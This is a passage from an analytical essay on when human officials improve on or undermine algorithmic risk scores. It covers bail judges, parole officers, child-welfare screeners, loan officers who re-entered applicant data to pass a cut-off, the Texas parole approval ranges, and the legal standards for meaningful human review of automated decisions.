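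The result depends almost entirely on the random assignment of cases. Without it, the researchers could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the score. With random assignment, they found that at least 87% did worse, even when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the remaining defendants.

Angelova and colleagues also weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, in case some judges had tolerated missed court dates to prevent violence. By this measure, 91% of judges did worse than the score. About a third of judges produced smaller gaps than the score did between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so the judges as a group were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

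The judges had little information beyond a written report. They usually decided before the video hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes and typically included no questions to the defendant. An official who had interviewed the defendant or called their employer might have more to add.

### What the better judges did differently

The researchers compared the judges who were very likely to do worse than the score with all the others. On average, the first group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the score's. The second group's was 1.5 points below it, even though that group included judges beyond the 10% who beat the score.

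The two groups overrode the score about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no measurable difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. A judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise), so the differences were not just luck.

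The researchers then used the same facts as the score to build a model of each group that predicted whom its judges would release. The two models performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the score. But the better judges outperformed their model, while the worse judges underperformed theirs. Both groups must have been responding to things the score doesn't use, which improved the better judges' decisions and worsened the other group's.

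Some of those things were in the report. The worse judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were also more willing to release defendants for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although those factors did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the worse ones said they gave more weight to demographic facts, mainly race.

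After judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The worse judges accounted for the drop, and the better ones showed no significant change. The release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly changed for white defendants. Misconduct among those released did not measurably decrease.

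The better judges may have done well partly because of the conditions they set for release, not only because they predicted better. They more often ordered supervision before trial (by 13 points) and treatment for drug or alcohol problems (by 9 points), while the worse judges more often set money bail. Someone who attends treatment, or who has an officer checking on him, may be less likely to get into trouble. The comparison with the score cannot separate any such effect from skill in choosing whom to release.

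### Officers who change risk levels

Probation and parole officers use risk scores to decide how closely to supervise people living in the community. Researchers can see whether those people reoffend whichever supervision level the officer chooses, so missing outcomes are much less of a problem than in bail research.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. The federal risk assessment tool has 15 items and sorts people into four risk levels. Officers changed the level in 10.6% of cases, nearly always upwards. The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that the tool rates a randomly chosen person who was later rearrested as higher risk than a randomly chosen person who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

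| Reason for the override | People | AUC of the original level | AUC of the officer's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's own discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the damage came from the policy on sex offences. Officers using it moved 93% of people to the highest level, so the level was of little use for telling them apart. In effect, the policy was a second rule added to the first, with little judgement about individuals. Rearrest for any crime may also be the wrong measure of its success, since the policy presumably aims to prevent another sex offence, however rare.

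Accuracy fell much less where officers used their own discretion. The reason they gave most often was a substance abuse problem, cited in a quarter of the cases that researchers could code. The tool already scores substance abuse, so these officers may have been counting it twice.

Some of the apparent loss of accuracy could also be successful prevention. Closer supervision may have stopped some people from reoffending, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate among overridden cases was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But that comparison can't rule out prevention, because both sets of levels cover the same people and the overall rate would be identical however well the supervision had worked.

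Results in Ontario were similar. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) used records on 40,539 people. Assessors had changed the risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those changes were increases. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

Orton's earlier master's thesis on the same people, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), has more mixed results. For non-violent offenders, she found no significant difference between the original and adjusted levels. For violent and sexual offenders, the original levels were significantly better at predicting reoffending in general. The adjusted levels were slightly better at predicting new sex offences, and although this difference was not statistically significant, it fits the idea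 that assessors were worried about a particular danger that a general score measures poorly.

Excessive caution can't be the only reason overrides reduce accuracy. Cohen and colleagues describe a smaller Canadian study by Guay and Parent in which accuracy also fell, even though 144 of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level.

### Parole interviewers without a score

*Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* (Carroll, Wiener and colleagues, 1982) is the Pennsylvania study that Dawes and colleagues used in their case for formulas. It examined 1,035 parole decisions and followed 838 parolees for a year. Pennsylvania had no scoring rule at the time, so the study tests unaided judgement, not overrides. It largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because the board eventually paroled all but 42 of the 946 prisoners in the follow-up.

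Besides the interviewers' ratings, the study tested the recommendations of prison staff and case analysts and the first decision to grant or refuse parole. None of these significantly predicted whether a parolee would fail, commit a crime, break the conditions of parole or abscond. This may be partly because interviewers spent only five to ten minutes reading a typical file.

The interviewers did somewhat better on a narrower question. Among the 88 parolees convicted of new crimes, the interviewers' earlier ratings of "assaultive potential" had a correlation of .27 with the seriousness of the new crime. A history of heroin use alone had a higher correlation, .45. The interviewers also rated whether each prisoner had an alcohol problem, and that rating was one of only three variables that helped a formula predict new convictions. They evidently noticed some useful things, even though their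 overall forecasts were poor.

The three-fact statistical formula for predicting failure on parole was also weak. It had a correlation of .22 and classified no more cases correctly than a guess that every parolee would succeed. A board that followed it would have ranked prisoners slightly better, but could not have reliably identified those who would fail.

### Georgia's parole officers

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a working paper from Georgia, is more favourable to overrides. It covers people paroled between 2013 and 2015. Powell was a director at the state agency that supervised them. A score of 1 to 5 meant standard supervision, 6 to 8 high supervision, and 9 or 10 specialised supervision. The analysis includes 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off. Officers overrode the score to impose stricter supervision in 1,254 cases and lighter supervision in 941.

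Stricter supervision than the score recommended was associated with a three-year rearrest rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. Lighter supervision was not associated with a significant difference. If both results reflect the effects of supervision, officers were good at identifying people who would benefit from more attention, and could supervise others less closely with little harm to public safety.

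The study's main weakness is that officers chose which cases to override. Assamidanov and Powell describe the assignment of parolees to officers as random. Random assignment keeps differences between officers from distorting the result, but it doesn't make the parolees an officer picks for stricter supervision comparable to the rest. They argue that any bias works against their finding, since officers reserve stricter supervision for people they consider more dangerous. But this assumes the officers are right about who is dangerous, which the study was supposed to test.

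Their own data give some reason for doubt. The people whom officers moved to stricter supervision had more arrests for violence than those whose officers followed the score, but they were older and had fewer felony arrests overall. Fewer of them had been in prison for a property offence (23% against 35%). In Pennsylvania, property offenders and younger parolees were more likely to be convicted of new crimes. Georgia's officers may therefore have chosen people who were less likely than average to be rearrested, as federal officers seem to have done. The estimated benefit fell from 8.0 points to 6.0 when the researchers adjusted for criminal history, which suggests that at least part of it came from which people the officers chose.

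So the Georgia and federal results may not conflict. In both places, people whom officers moved up reoffended less than expected for their new level. Cohen and colleagues take this to mean that the overrides predicted reoffending poorly, while Assamidanov and Powell think supervision reduced it. Testing which explanation is right would require randomly varying the level of supervision among people whom officers want to move up.

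### Screeners who saw the wrong score

Better evidence that people can catch a rule's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer tool uses records on the family to score, from 1 to 20, how likely the children are to be removed from home or to be the subject of another report. A removal score of 18 or more makes the case a "mandatory screen-in", but with a supervisor's approval, a screener can still decline to investigate.

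After the tool had been running for some time, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so screeners had seen scores based on incorrect facts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the correct scores and compared screeners' decisions in cases where they had seen the right score with those where they had seen a wrong one.

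Screeners overrode the tool's recommendation more often when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. They did not know that some scores were wrong, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up much of the family history the tool used, so they had a chance to notice when a score did not fit.

This doesn't show that the screeners made better decisions overall than a correctly working tool would have. Most of the scoring errors were small, and the study compared decisions with the recalculated score rather than with what later happened to the child. Some recalculated scores also used information that was unavailable at the time of the call, because the person suspected of harming the child can change as a case develops. The evidence does support De-Arteaga and colleagues' narrower argument against full automation, since a system without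 screeners would have acted on every faulty score.

They also found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial and economic disparities in the screeners' decisions. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' uneven use of a bail score appears to have widened the racial gap.

But people catch some kinds of errors better than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing clerical mistakes. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent crimes.

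### What makes an override worth allowing

To improve on the score, an official has to know something relevant that it leaves out, as in the broken-leg example. Allegheny's screeners had the telephone call, while the city's bail judges had a page of extra details, many of them unhelpful. Angelova and colleagues summarise research in which an algorithm's predictions made radiologists' diagnoses more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had background information about the patient. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more. Hiring managers seem to have had no such advantage, since those who more often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees.

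Officials also need to find out which of their extra facts matter. The bail judges had little chance to learn this. When a released defendant was arrested again, the case usually went to a different judge, so the one who had released him might never hear of it. That may be why experienced judges did no better than new ones. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges regularly about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, but they did not test whether this would help. Such reports would cover only mistaken releases, so they may just make judges stricter.

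Officials already have an incentive to be strict. If a released prisoner commits a murder, people will ask who let him out, while a needless refusal goes unnoticed. This may explain why nearly all the overrides in the federal system and Ontario were upward. A lenient recommendation can offset some of this pressure, because the official can cite it if the decision is criticized. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with the idea that the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge. But fear of blame can't explain all overrides, because the judges in Angelova's city released more than half of the defendants whom their tool recommended detaining.

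As the override test implies, reviewers have less to add when the rule is good. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's simple points system with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse than the rule rose from 90% to 95%. Reviewers have more to correct when a rule has a fault like Allegheny's, which can appear without warning even after the rule has worked well for years. An agency may therefore want reviewers who rarely change an answer but can tell when the facts behind it are wrong.

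## Changing the inputs or the cut-off instead of the decision

Allegheny County's screeners noticed when the facts behind a score were wrong, but an employee whose pay depends on the score may have a reason to falsify them. Even if an institution forbids overrides, someone still enters the facts and someone sets the cut-off, and either can change the decision without breaking the rule. The conformance rate will then be 100%, whether or not the rule influenced the decisions.

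### Loan officers who scored applications again

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a large European bank that had taken away its loan officers' discretion over consumer loans. An officer typed in the applicant's details, and a computer returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The rating used only hard information, meaning facts such as income, debts and account history that someone could in principle check. If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the computer rejected the application. The officer could not override the rejection or add her own opinion of the applicant, but she could change the details and ask for a new rating.

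She had good reason to do so. Officers could earn a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary. The bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. The average fee for completing a loan was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving the rating by one step, so getting the applicant past the cut-off mattered most. The bank's risk managers checked a random sample of the paperwork afterwards, but nobody checked each loan before it was granted.

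The bank's official records kept only the last rating for each application, but a little-used risk-management system stored every attempt. Officers generally did not know about this system. The researchers obtained 442,255 ratings from it, covering 242,011 applications made between May 2008 and June 2010.

One of these applications shows how an officer could get a loan past the cut-off. On 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11, an officer entered a request for €4,000 from a customer with a net income of €1,900 a month and debts of €23,000. The rating came back as 12, and the computer rejected the loan. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. She then seems to have had second thoughts, rejecting the application herself and correcting the debts to €19,000. With that figure, the rating missed the cut-off again. She changed the debts back to €10,000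 and booked the loan, so the official record lists debts of €10,000 and a rating that met the cut-off.

The same pattern appears across the bank, so one dishonest officer cannot explain it. Until the end of 2008 the cut-off was 14. Officers scored applicants an average of 2.09 times if their first rating was 14, which passed, and 3.23 times if it was 15, which just failed. On 1 January 2009 the managers, worried about the European economy, tightened the cut-off to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The jump in attempts moved to the new cut-off, with an average of 1.93 attempts for a first rating of 11 and 2.76 for a 12. Officers now made fewer attempts for most first ratings of 15 or worse, presumably because those applicants had become too hard to rescue.

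The corrected loans were less safe than other loans with the same final rating, which suggests that officers were not only fixing honest mistakes. Honest corrections could explain a jump at any cut-off, because people may check their typing more carefully after a rejection, but they should have left the corrected loans about as safe as the others.

| Loans that only just met the cut-off | Defaulted within a year, scored once or twice | Defaulted within a year, scored more than twice |
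|---|---|---|
| Final rating 14, before 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| Final rating 11, from 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The gap almost disappeared two steps clear of the cut-off. The extra attempts are therefore unlikely to have been merely a sign of complicated finances, which might take longer to enter and also make people less reliable at repaying.

Berg and colleagues also found more defaults where officers had rescored quickly and where they had lowered the applicant's recorded debts or expenses. An officer needs a document to support added income but can leave out a debt without one. An applicant's first rating predicted default, but the improvement between the first and last ratings did not. So these officers do not seem to have been acting on private knowledge about good borrowers, unlike some officials who override a score.

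Across all loans, the default rate was about 2.5%, and going from one attempt to between two and three was associated with a rise of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. That rise is small for any one borrower but expensive for a bank. In the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. They found manipulation by many officers, and more by low performers towards the end of the year.

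Default rates rose slightly after the bank tightened its cut-off to limit risk, even though it no longer accepted anyone with a final rating of 12 to 14. They rose from 2.16% to 2.28% for loans scored once or twice and from 3.33% to 3.67% for the rest. The recession may explain this, and defaults might have risen further under the old cut-off.

Officers made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account records that officers could not edit. This suggests that taking inputs from sources that people with a stake in the result can't edit would be a partial remedy. Berg and colleagues themselves recommend that banks either fix the incentives or build reliable ways to detect false entries.

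### Officers who ignored bad news

An employee can also change the inputs to a decision by leaving something out. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, studied a pay experiment at a large American bank. Its officers, unlike those in Europe, were supposed to use their judgement. An officer interviewed each small-business owner and summed up her opinion in a risk rating. That rating was the bank's main record of soft information, the impressions of a borrower that credit scores don't capture.

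In 2005 the bank put about half of its small-business loan officers in New England on a new pay scheme. They received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they decided. The other officers kept their fixed salaries. The bank assigned officers to the two groups by which of two old personnel computer systems held their records. This assignment was not random, but Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant differences between the groups' applications or decisions in the year before.

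The managers hoped the bonus would encourage officers to find new customers, but the number and quality of applications did not measurably change. Officers on the bonus made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. They approved more than the customer had asked for in 17.4% of approved loans, compared with about 3.5% in the other group. Defaults rose by 24%. The bank's risk managers noticed the defaults at the beginning of 2006 and had the scheme stopped.

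The approved loans looked as good as those in the other group, with similar credit scores, interest rates and ratings from the officers themselves. But the weight of the external credit scores in approval decisions nearly doubled, while the weight of the officers' own ratings fell by two-thirds, to a level that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The researchers conclude that officers approved applicants who looked good on paper and ignored unfavourable things they had learned about them.

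Earlier versions of the paper describe the officers' behaviour almost the other way round. Agarwal and Ben-David (2013), in *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, reported that officers on the bonus used their discretion more. In the February 2014 version, they wrote that the weight of the officers' ratings had doubled and that officers seemed to be pushing borderline applicants over the approval hurdle. The later account, revised in 2017 and published in 2018, supersedes these. The rise in defaults is more dependable than the explanation for it, because every version reports the rise (28% in the earlier ones), while the explanation changed.

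If the later explanation is right, officers caused harm by relying more on the scores. Credit scores also stopped predicting who would default among loans made by officers on the bonus. The researchers trace this to the larger loans. A statistical model of default still worked for loans of the usual size but failed for amounts outside the range it was fitted on. So an acceptable score can stop indicating the same risk of default even if the bank changes neither its scoring model nor its cut-off.

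### Approval ranges in Texas

A parole board can keep the same scores but change what counts as following them. The Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines Annual Report FY 2025* (2026) recounts how Texas has done this. In 1987 the board began setting tentative parole dates using a score that combined the prisoner's risk, the severity of the offence and the time served. Members could override the date only for reasons on a limited list that the board had drawn up. This was similar to Michigan's presumption, because an override was a clearly identifiable decision that needed a particular kind of reason.

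A state policy council studied how the board was using these guidelines and recommended new ones in 1996. It wanted criteria that predicted risk and that staff would apply consistently, but that also reflected the board's own policy. The replacement guidelines came into use in September 2001. They put each prisoner at a level from 1 (the poorest prospects on parole) to 7 (the best), based on assessed risk and the severity of the offence. A consultant set a range of recommended approval rates for each level so that the board could monitor its compliance.

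A range of this kind applies to a group, so no single vote can depart from it. At level 4, for example, the expected approval rate is now 30% to 45%, and a panel can grant or refuse parole to any one prisoner at that level without departing from the guidelines. Panel members still give reasons for every vote, but they no longer have a recommendation about the individual prisoner to argue against.

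Texas law gives the parole board two ways to deal with approval rates that fall outside the recommended ranges. Under the Texas Government Code's *Annual Report on Guidelines Required*, the board must tell the legislature each year where this has happened, explain why, and list what it is doing "to meet the guidelines", which suggests changing its votes. The Texas Government Code's *Parole Guidelines and Range of Recommended Parole Approval Rates* also allows the board to modify the ranges "if parole approval rates differ significantly from the range". This clause sets no other condition, so the board may change a range because it has not kept to it.

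By law, the board must consider at its yearly review how well the guidelines and ranges predict successful parole and how well they reflect panels' decisions. It can hold the review in private but must make any change in an open meeting.

In April 2015 the board adopted new ranges, with help from a federally funded consultant. It cited new data and research since 2001, and said it expected actual rates to move closer to the recommended ones. But the Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles (2016) reported that panels had approved 27.47% of prisoners at level 4 in fiscal year 2015, below the range of 30% to 45%. It attributed this to a high rate of refusal among high-risk prisoners with offences of moderate severity. A committee met in January 2016 to rank new offences and re-rank old ones to try to resolve the variation.

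The April 2015 changes also moved that combination of high risk and moderate severity from level 4 to level 3, where it remains. In a hypothetical example, a board considers 100 people at level 4, 25 of whom have this combination. It paroles 5 of those 25 and 23 of the other 75, for an overall rate of 28%, which is below the range. If the 25 move to level 3, the rate at level 4 becomes 23 out of 75, or 31%, which is within the range even though nobody has voted differently. The move would still correct a mistake if these prisoners do worse on parole than others at level 4.

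### What the Texas ranges allow

By fiscal year 2025, approvals were within the range at every level. The last column of the table gives the votes of Ed Robertson, a board member in the Austin office.

| Level | Cases | Recommended approval rate | Approved statewide | Approved by Robertson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 0–20% | 8.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 5,224 | 15–35% | 23.8% | 36.3% |
| 3 | 12,662 | 25–40% | 28.2% | 35.8% |
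| 4 | 17,033 | 30–45% | 34.3% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 14,954 | 35–50% | 40.7% | 35.6% |
| 6 | 15,590 | 45–70% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| 7 | 3,085 | 65–100% | 78.2% | 61.2% |

The ranges are so wide that meeting them proves fairly little. The board approved 27,473 people, but it could have approved any number from about 23,300 to about 36,100 and still met all seven ranges. The ranges also overlap. A board that approved exactly 35% of prisoners at each of levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 would be within all four ranges, even though the level would make no difference to a prisoner's chances. Those levels account for 73% of the year's cases.

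Robertson's votes came close to that pattern. He approved between 35% and 42% of people at every level from 2 to 6, but he was outside the recommended range at only three of the seven levels. His cases may have been unusual, since board members also vote on serious cases that go to the full board. But the approval rates of the other board members, apart from the chair, rose much more clearly with the level. The chair's figures aren't comparable, because she votes last in those cases and mostly sees prisoners her colleagues have already approved.

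Statewide, approval rates rise at every step from level 1 to level 7. In Alabama, by contrast, low-risk applicants did hardly better than moderate-risk ones. The rise is better evidence that the levels influence the votes than the published agreement with the ranges, but it isn't proof, since panel members also know the prisoner's offence, record and conduct in prison.

The recommended ranges may themselves influence decisions somewhat. Each month, panel members receive their approval rates for every level to compare with the recommended ranges. A member whose rate at level 4 is below the range could respond by approving more people at that level, but the range gives no guidance on which people to approve.

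### Recalibration or surrender

The obvious defence of the Texas board is that it is normal to revise a rule in the light of experience. A rule that nobody revises goes out of date, as the American bank's default model did within a year of the new pay scheme. By 2015 the Texas ranges were 14 years old, and consultants had retested the risk score more than once. The board's decisions also changed. The approval rate at level 4 rose from 27% in 2015 to 34% in 2025, though the range for that level was the same in both years. Some of the rise probably comes from the reclassified prisoners, but panels also became more willing to grant parole in general. The overall approval rate was 25% in fiscal year 2001, according to the Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles, and 40% by 2025.

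This defence works for only some revisions. A revision is recalibration if it makes the rule serve its purpose better, and surrender if it only matches the rule to what officials were already doing. Both raise the conformance rate, so a higher rate could mean either.

The most useful evidence is what happened to the people on whom the rule and the officials disagreed. Suppose the European bank had noticed that its officers often found grounds to pass applicants first rated 12, and had moved the cut-off to 12 because it assumed the officers knew their customers. The default figures would have counted against the change, because applicants whom officers had repeatedly rescored defaulted more often than others with the same final rating. If they had defaulted less often, the bank would have had a reason to revise its scoring. A parole board that departs from its guidelines mostly by refusing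 parole will have little such evidence to justify a stricter rule.

The right place for a cut-off depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, so outcomes alone can't settle it. The European bank moved its cut-off from 14 to 11 because its managers had become more cautious, not because it had discovered that applicants rated 12 were worse than it had thought. This was hardly surrender, since the managers decided on the change openly, applied it to every applicant from a stated date, and stopped officers from making loans they wanted to make. A revision looks much more like surrender if it permits exactly what officials had been doing against the old rule, and if the same officials wrote it. It would also look much more like surrender if an AI developer raised a capability threshold in its safety framework just after a model had reached it.

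Comparing new decisions with the old rule also helps. Alabama's board paroled 17% of applicants in October 2025. If the old form would still have recommended parole for about 79% of them, the board would have agreed with it in at most 38% of cases, counting the 17% it paroled and the 21% the form would not have recommended. The change in applicants that month might raise this figure somewhat, but it would still be far below the 90% agreement that the state published under the new form.

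The Texas evidence is more mixed. Retesting the risk score looks like recalibration, because it checks whether the score still predicts how people do on parole. The new ranges are harder to defend as recalibration, since no study of reoffending can show that 30% to 45% is the right share of level 4 prisoners to release. The board's 2025 annual report gives each voter's approval rate at every level, but it does not give how many parolees from each level returned to prison or compare the year's decisions with the 2001 ranges.

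## Human sign-off that hides what decided the case

Sometimes a score settles a case and an employee just signs the letter. This is nominal review, meaning human review that an institution formally requires but that seldom changes the outcome. At other times an official decides for her own reasons and writes that she considered the whole file, so nobody can tell which rule she applied, if any. In both cases, the record names a human decision-maker but omits what decided the case.

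### The SCHUFA judgment

A German lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a private credit-scoring company, gave it unfavourable information about her. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repaying a loan, based on the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

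That last point mattered because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If the lender alone made the decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA. The data protection regulator in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be the automated decision.

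The court held that it could. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) applies three conditions. First, there must be a decision, which the court read broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which was not in dispute for the score itself. Third, it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Here the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. Because the bank "draws strongly" on the score, the score significantly affects the applicant regardless of who signs the refusal.

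The court also pointed out that the opposite answer would have left a gap in people's right under the GDPR to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

Under the judgment, a credit score that lenders rely on heavily is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute met the last condition.

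The judges also didn't say how much reliance counts as "strongly". They inferred strong reliance from how regularly refusals followed bad scores, but that can't distinguish a bank that simply follows the score from one whose staff study each file and usually agree with it. The same question arises outside credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023) reports that on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people.

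### What counts as human involvement

British law now explicitly defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that the new provisions replaced Article 22 in the UK on 5 February 2026 and turned a general prohibition into a more permissive system of safeguards. A British company therefore has less to gain from a nominal reviewer than it did under the prohibition. But if the regulator accepts the reviewer as genuine, the company still avoids duties such as letting people contest the decision.

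The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out its criteria for human review in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should have the authority to change the decision and enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. Before the decision takes effect, she should consider the data behind it. The ICO expects this in every case, because spot checks leave some people without a reviewer. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as review. Organisations should keep a record of how the person was involved.

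Most of these criteria concern what the reviewer can do, which an outsider can check from a job description. Checking whether she used her authority is harder. The ICO gives the example of an HR manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from an automatic clocking-in system. A manager who glanced at the data for five seconds could claim to have reviewed it.

Employers seem to fall short even of the basic requirement. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. The employers volunteered to talk and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding doesn't show how common the problem is across the economy.

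### Green's case against human oversight

Clearer criteria would not satisfy Ben Green. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance and other documents that call for human oversight of such algorithms, and sorts them into three types.

| What the policy calls for | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Any token human involvement satisfies the wording |
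| Human discretion over the result | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in harmful ways |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Nobody defines it, and its usual ingredients seldom improve decisions |

The ingredients in the last row are authority to disagree, an understanding of the algorithm, and attention to other information. Green cites experiments in which explanations of an algorithm's advice led people to trust the advice more, even when it was wrong. He also cites evidence that people keep deferring to automated systems after training and explicit instructions to check them.

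Green then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because it makes a flawed tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, but let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, and then it needs to be good enough to do so.

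Oversight also shifts blame onto lower-level staff. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had been careless, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to give him such an unreliable system. Green thinks oversight would let leaders escape responsibility in this way even if reviewers were good at catching errors.

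He would make agencies justify a tool before they adopt it. An agency would have to show in writing that the tool is reliable and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgement. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would have to test how people perform with the tool, first in experiments with lay people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it.

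### Replies to Green

Green finds that human reviewers can trust algorithms too much or reject their advice too often. Police in London overestimated the accuracy of facial recognition matches threefold, whereas American judges often rejected advice to release defendants. Encouraging reviewers to disagree with the algorithm might help with the first fault but worsen the second. Green also mentions an exception, Allegheny County's screeners, who caught many faulty scores. He calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight. One promising idea is to have people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer.

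His advice on incomplete algorithms is also too strict for some cases. He says that if an algorithm leaves out something essential to the decision, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. That is sensible for a factor that comes up often, but nobody can list every broken-leg case in advance, and an agency that gives up the algorithm may go back to unaided judgement, which seldom predicts better than a formula. His approval process has a similar drawback, because officials would keep making their own mistakes while the agency ran its experiments.

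The argument about blame still holds despite these replies, because it doesn't depend on how well reviewers perform. But removing the reviewer from the Detroit case would not have made the chief any readier to accept responsibility. That would require a rule about who is accountable for choosing the system, which Green's written justification would provide.

### How seeing a score changes what people weigh

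Even a conscientious reviewer may not know how much a score has influenced her. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this with 2,140 people recruited online. Some considered whether to release defendants before trial, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Both decisions involve more than risk, since jailing a defendant takes away his liberty and the loans exist to help people on low incomes.

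A score could change such decisions by changing how risky people think a case is, or by changing how much risk matters to them. To separate the two, the researchers showed the score to only some participants, and within each group had about three-quarters make decisions and the rest estimate risks. They didn't ask the same person for both, because asking about risk would have drawn attention to it. Instead, they took the average estimate for each case as the risk that the decision-makers perceived, and fitted this model:

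log-odds of detention or refusal = *a* + *b*·risk + *c*·shown + *d*·(risk × shown)

Here "shown" is 1 for participants who saw the score and 0 for the others. If the score changed only people's estimates, *c* and *d* would be zero.

In the bail setting, participants who saw the score gave more weight to perceived risk. Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Participants who saw the score were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and 8.7 points more likely to detain one at 60%. In simulations, this change in weighing lowered detention overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

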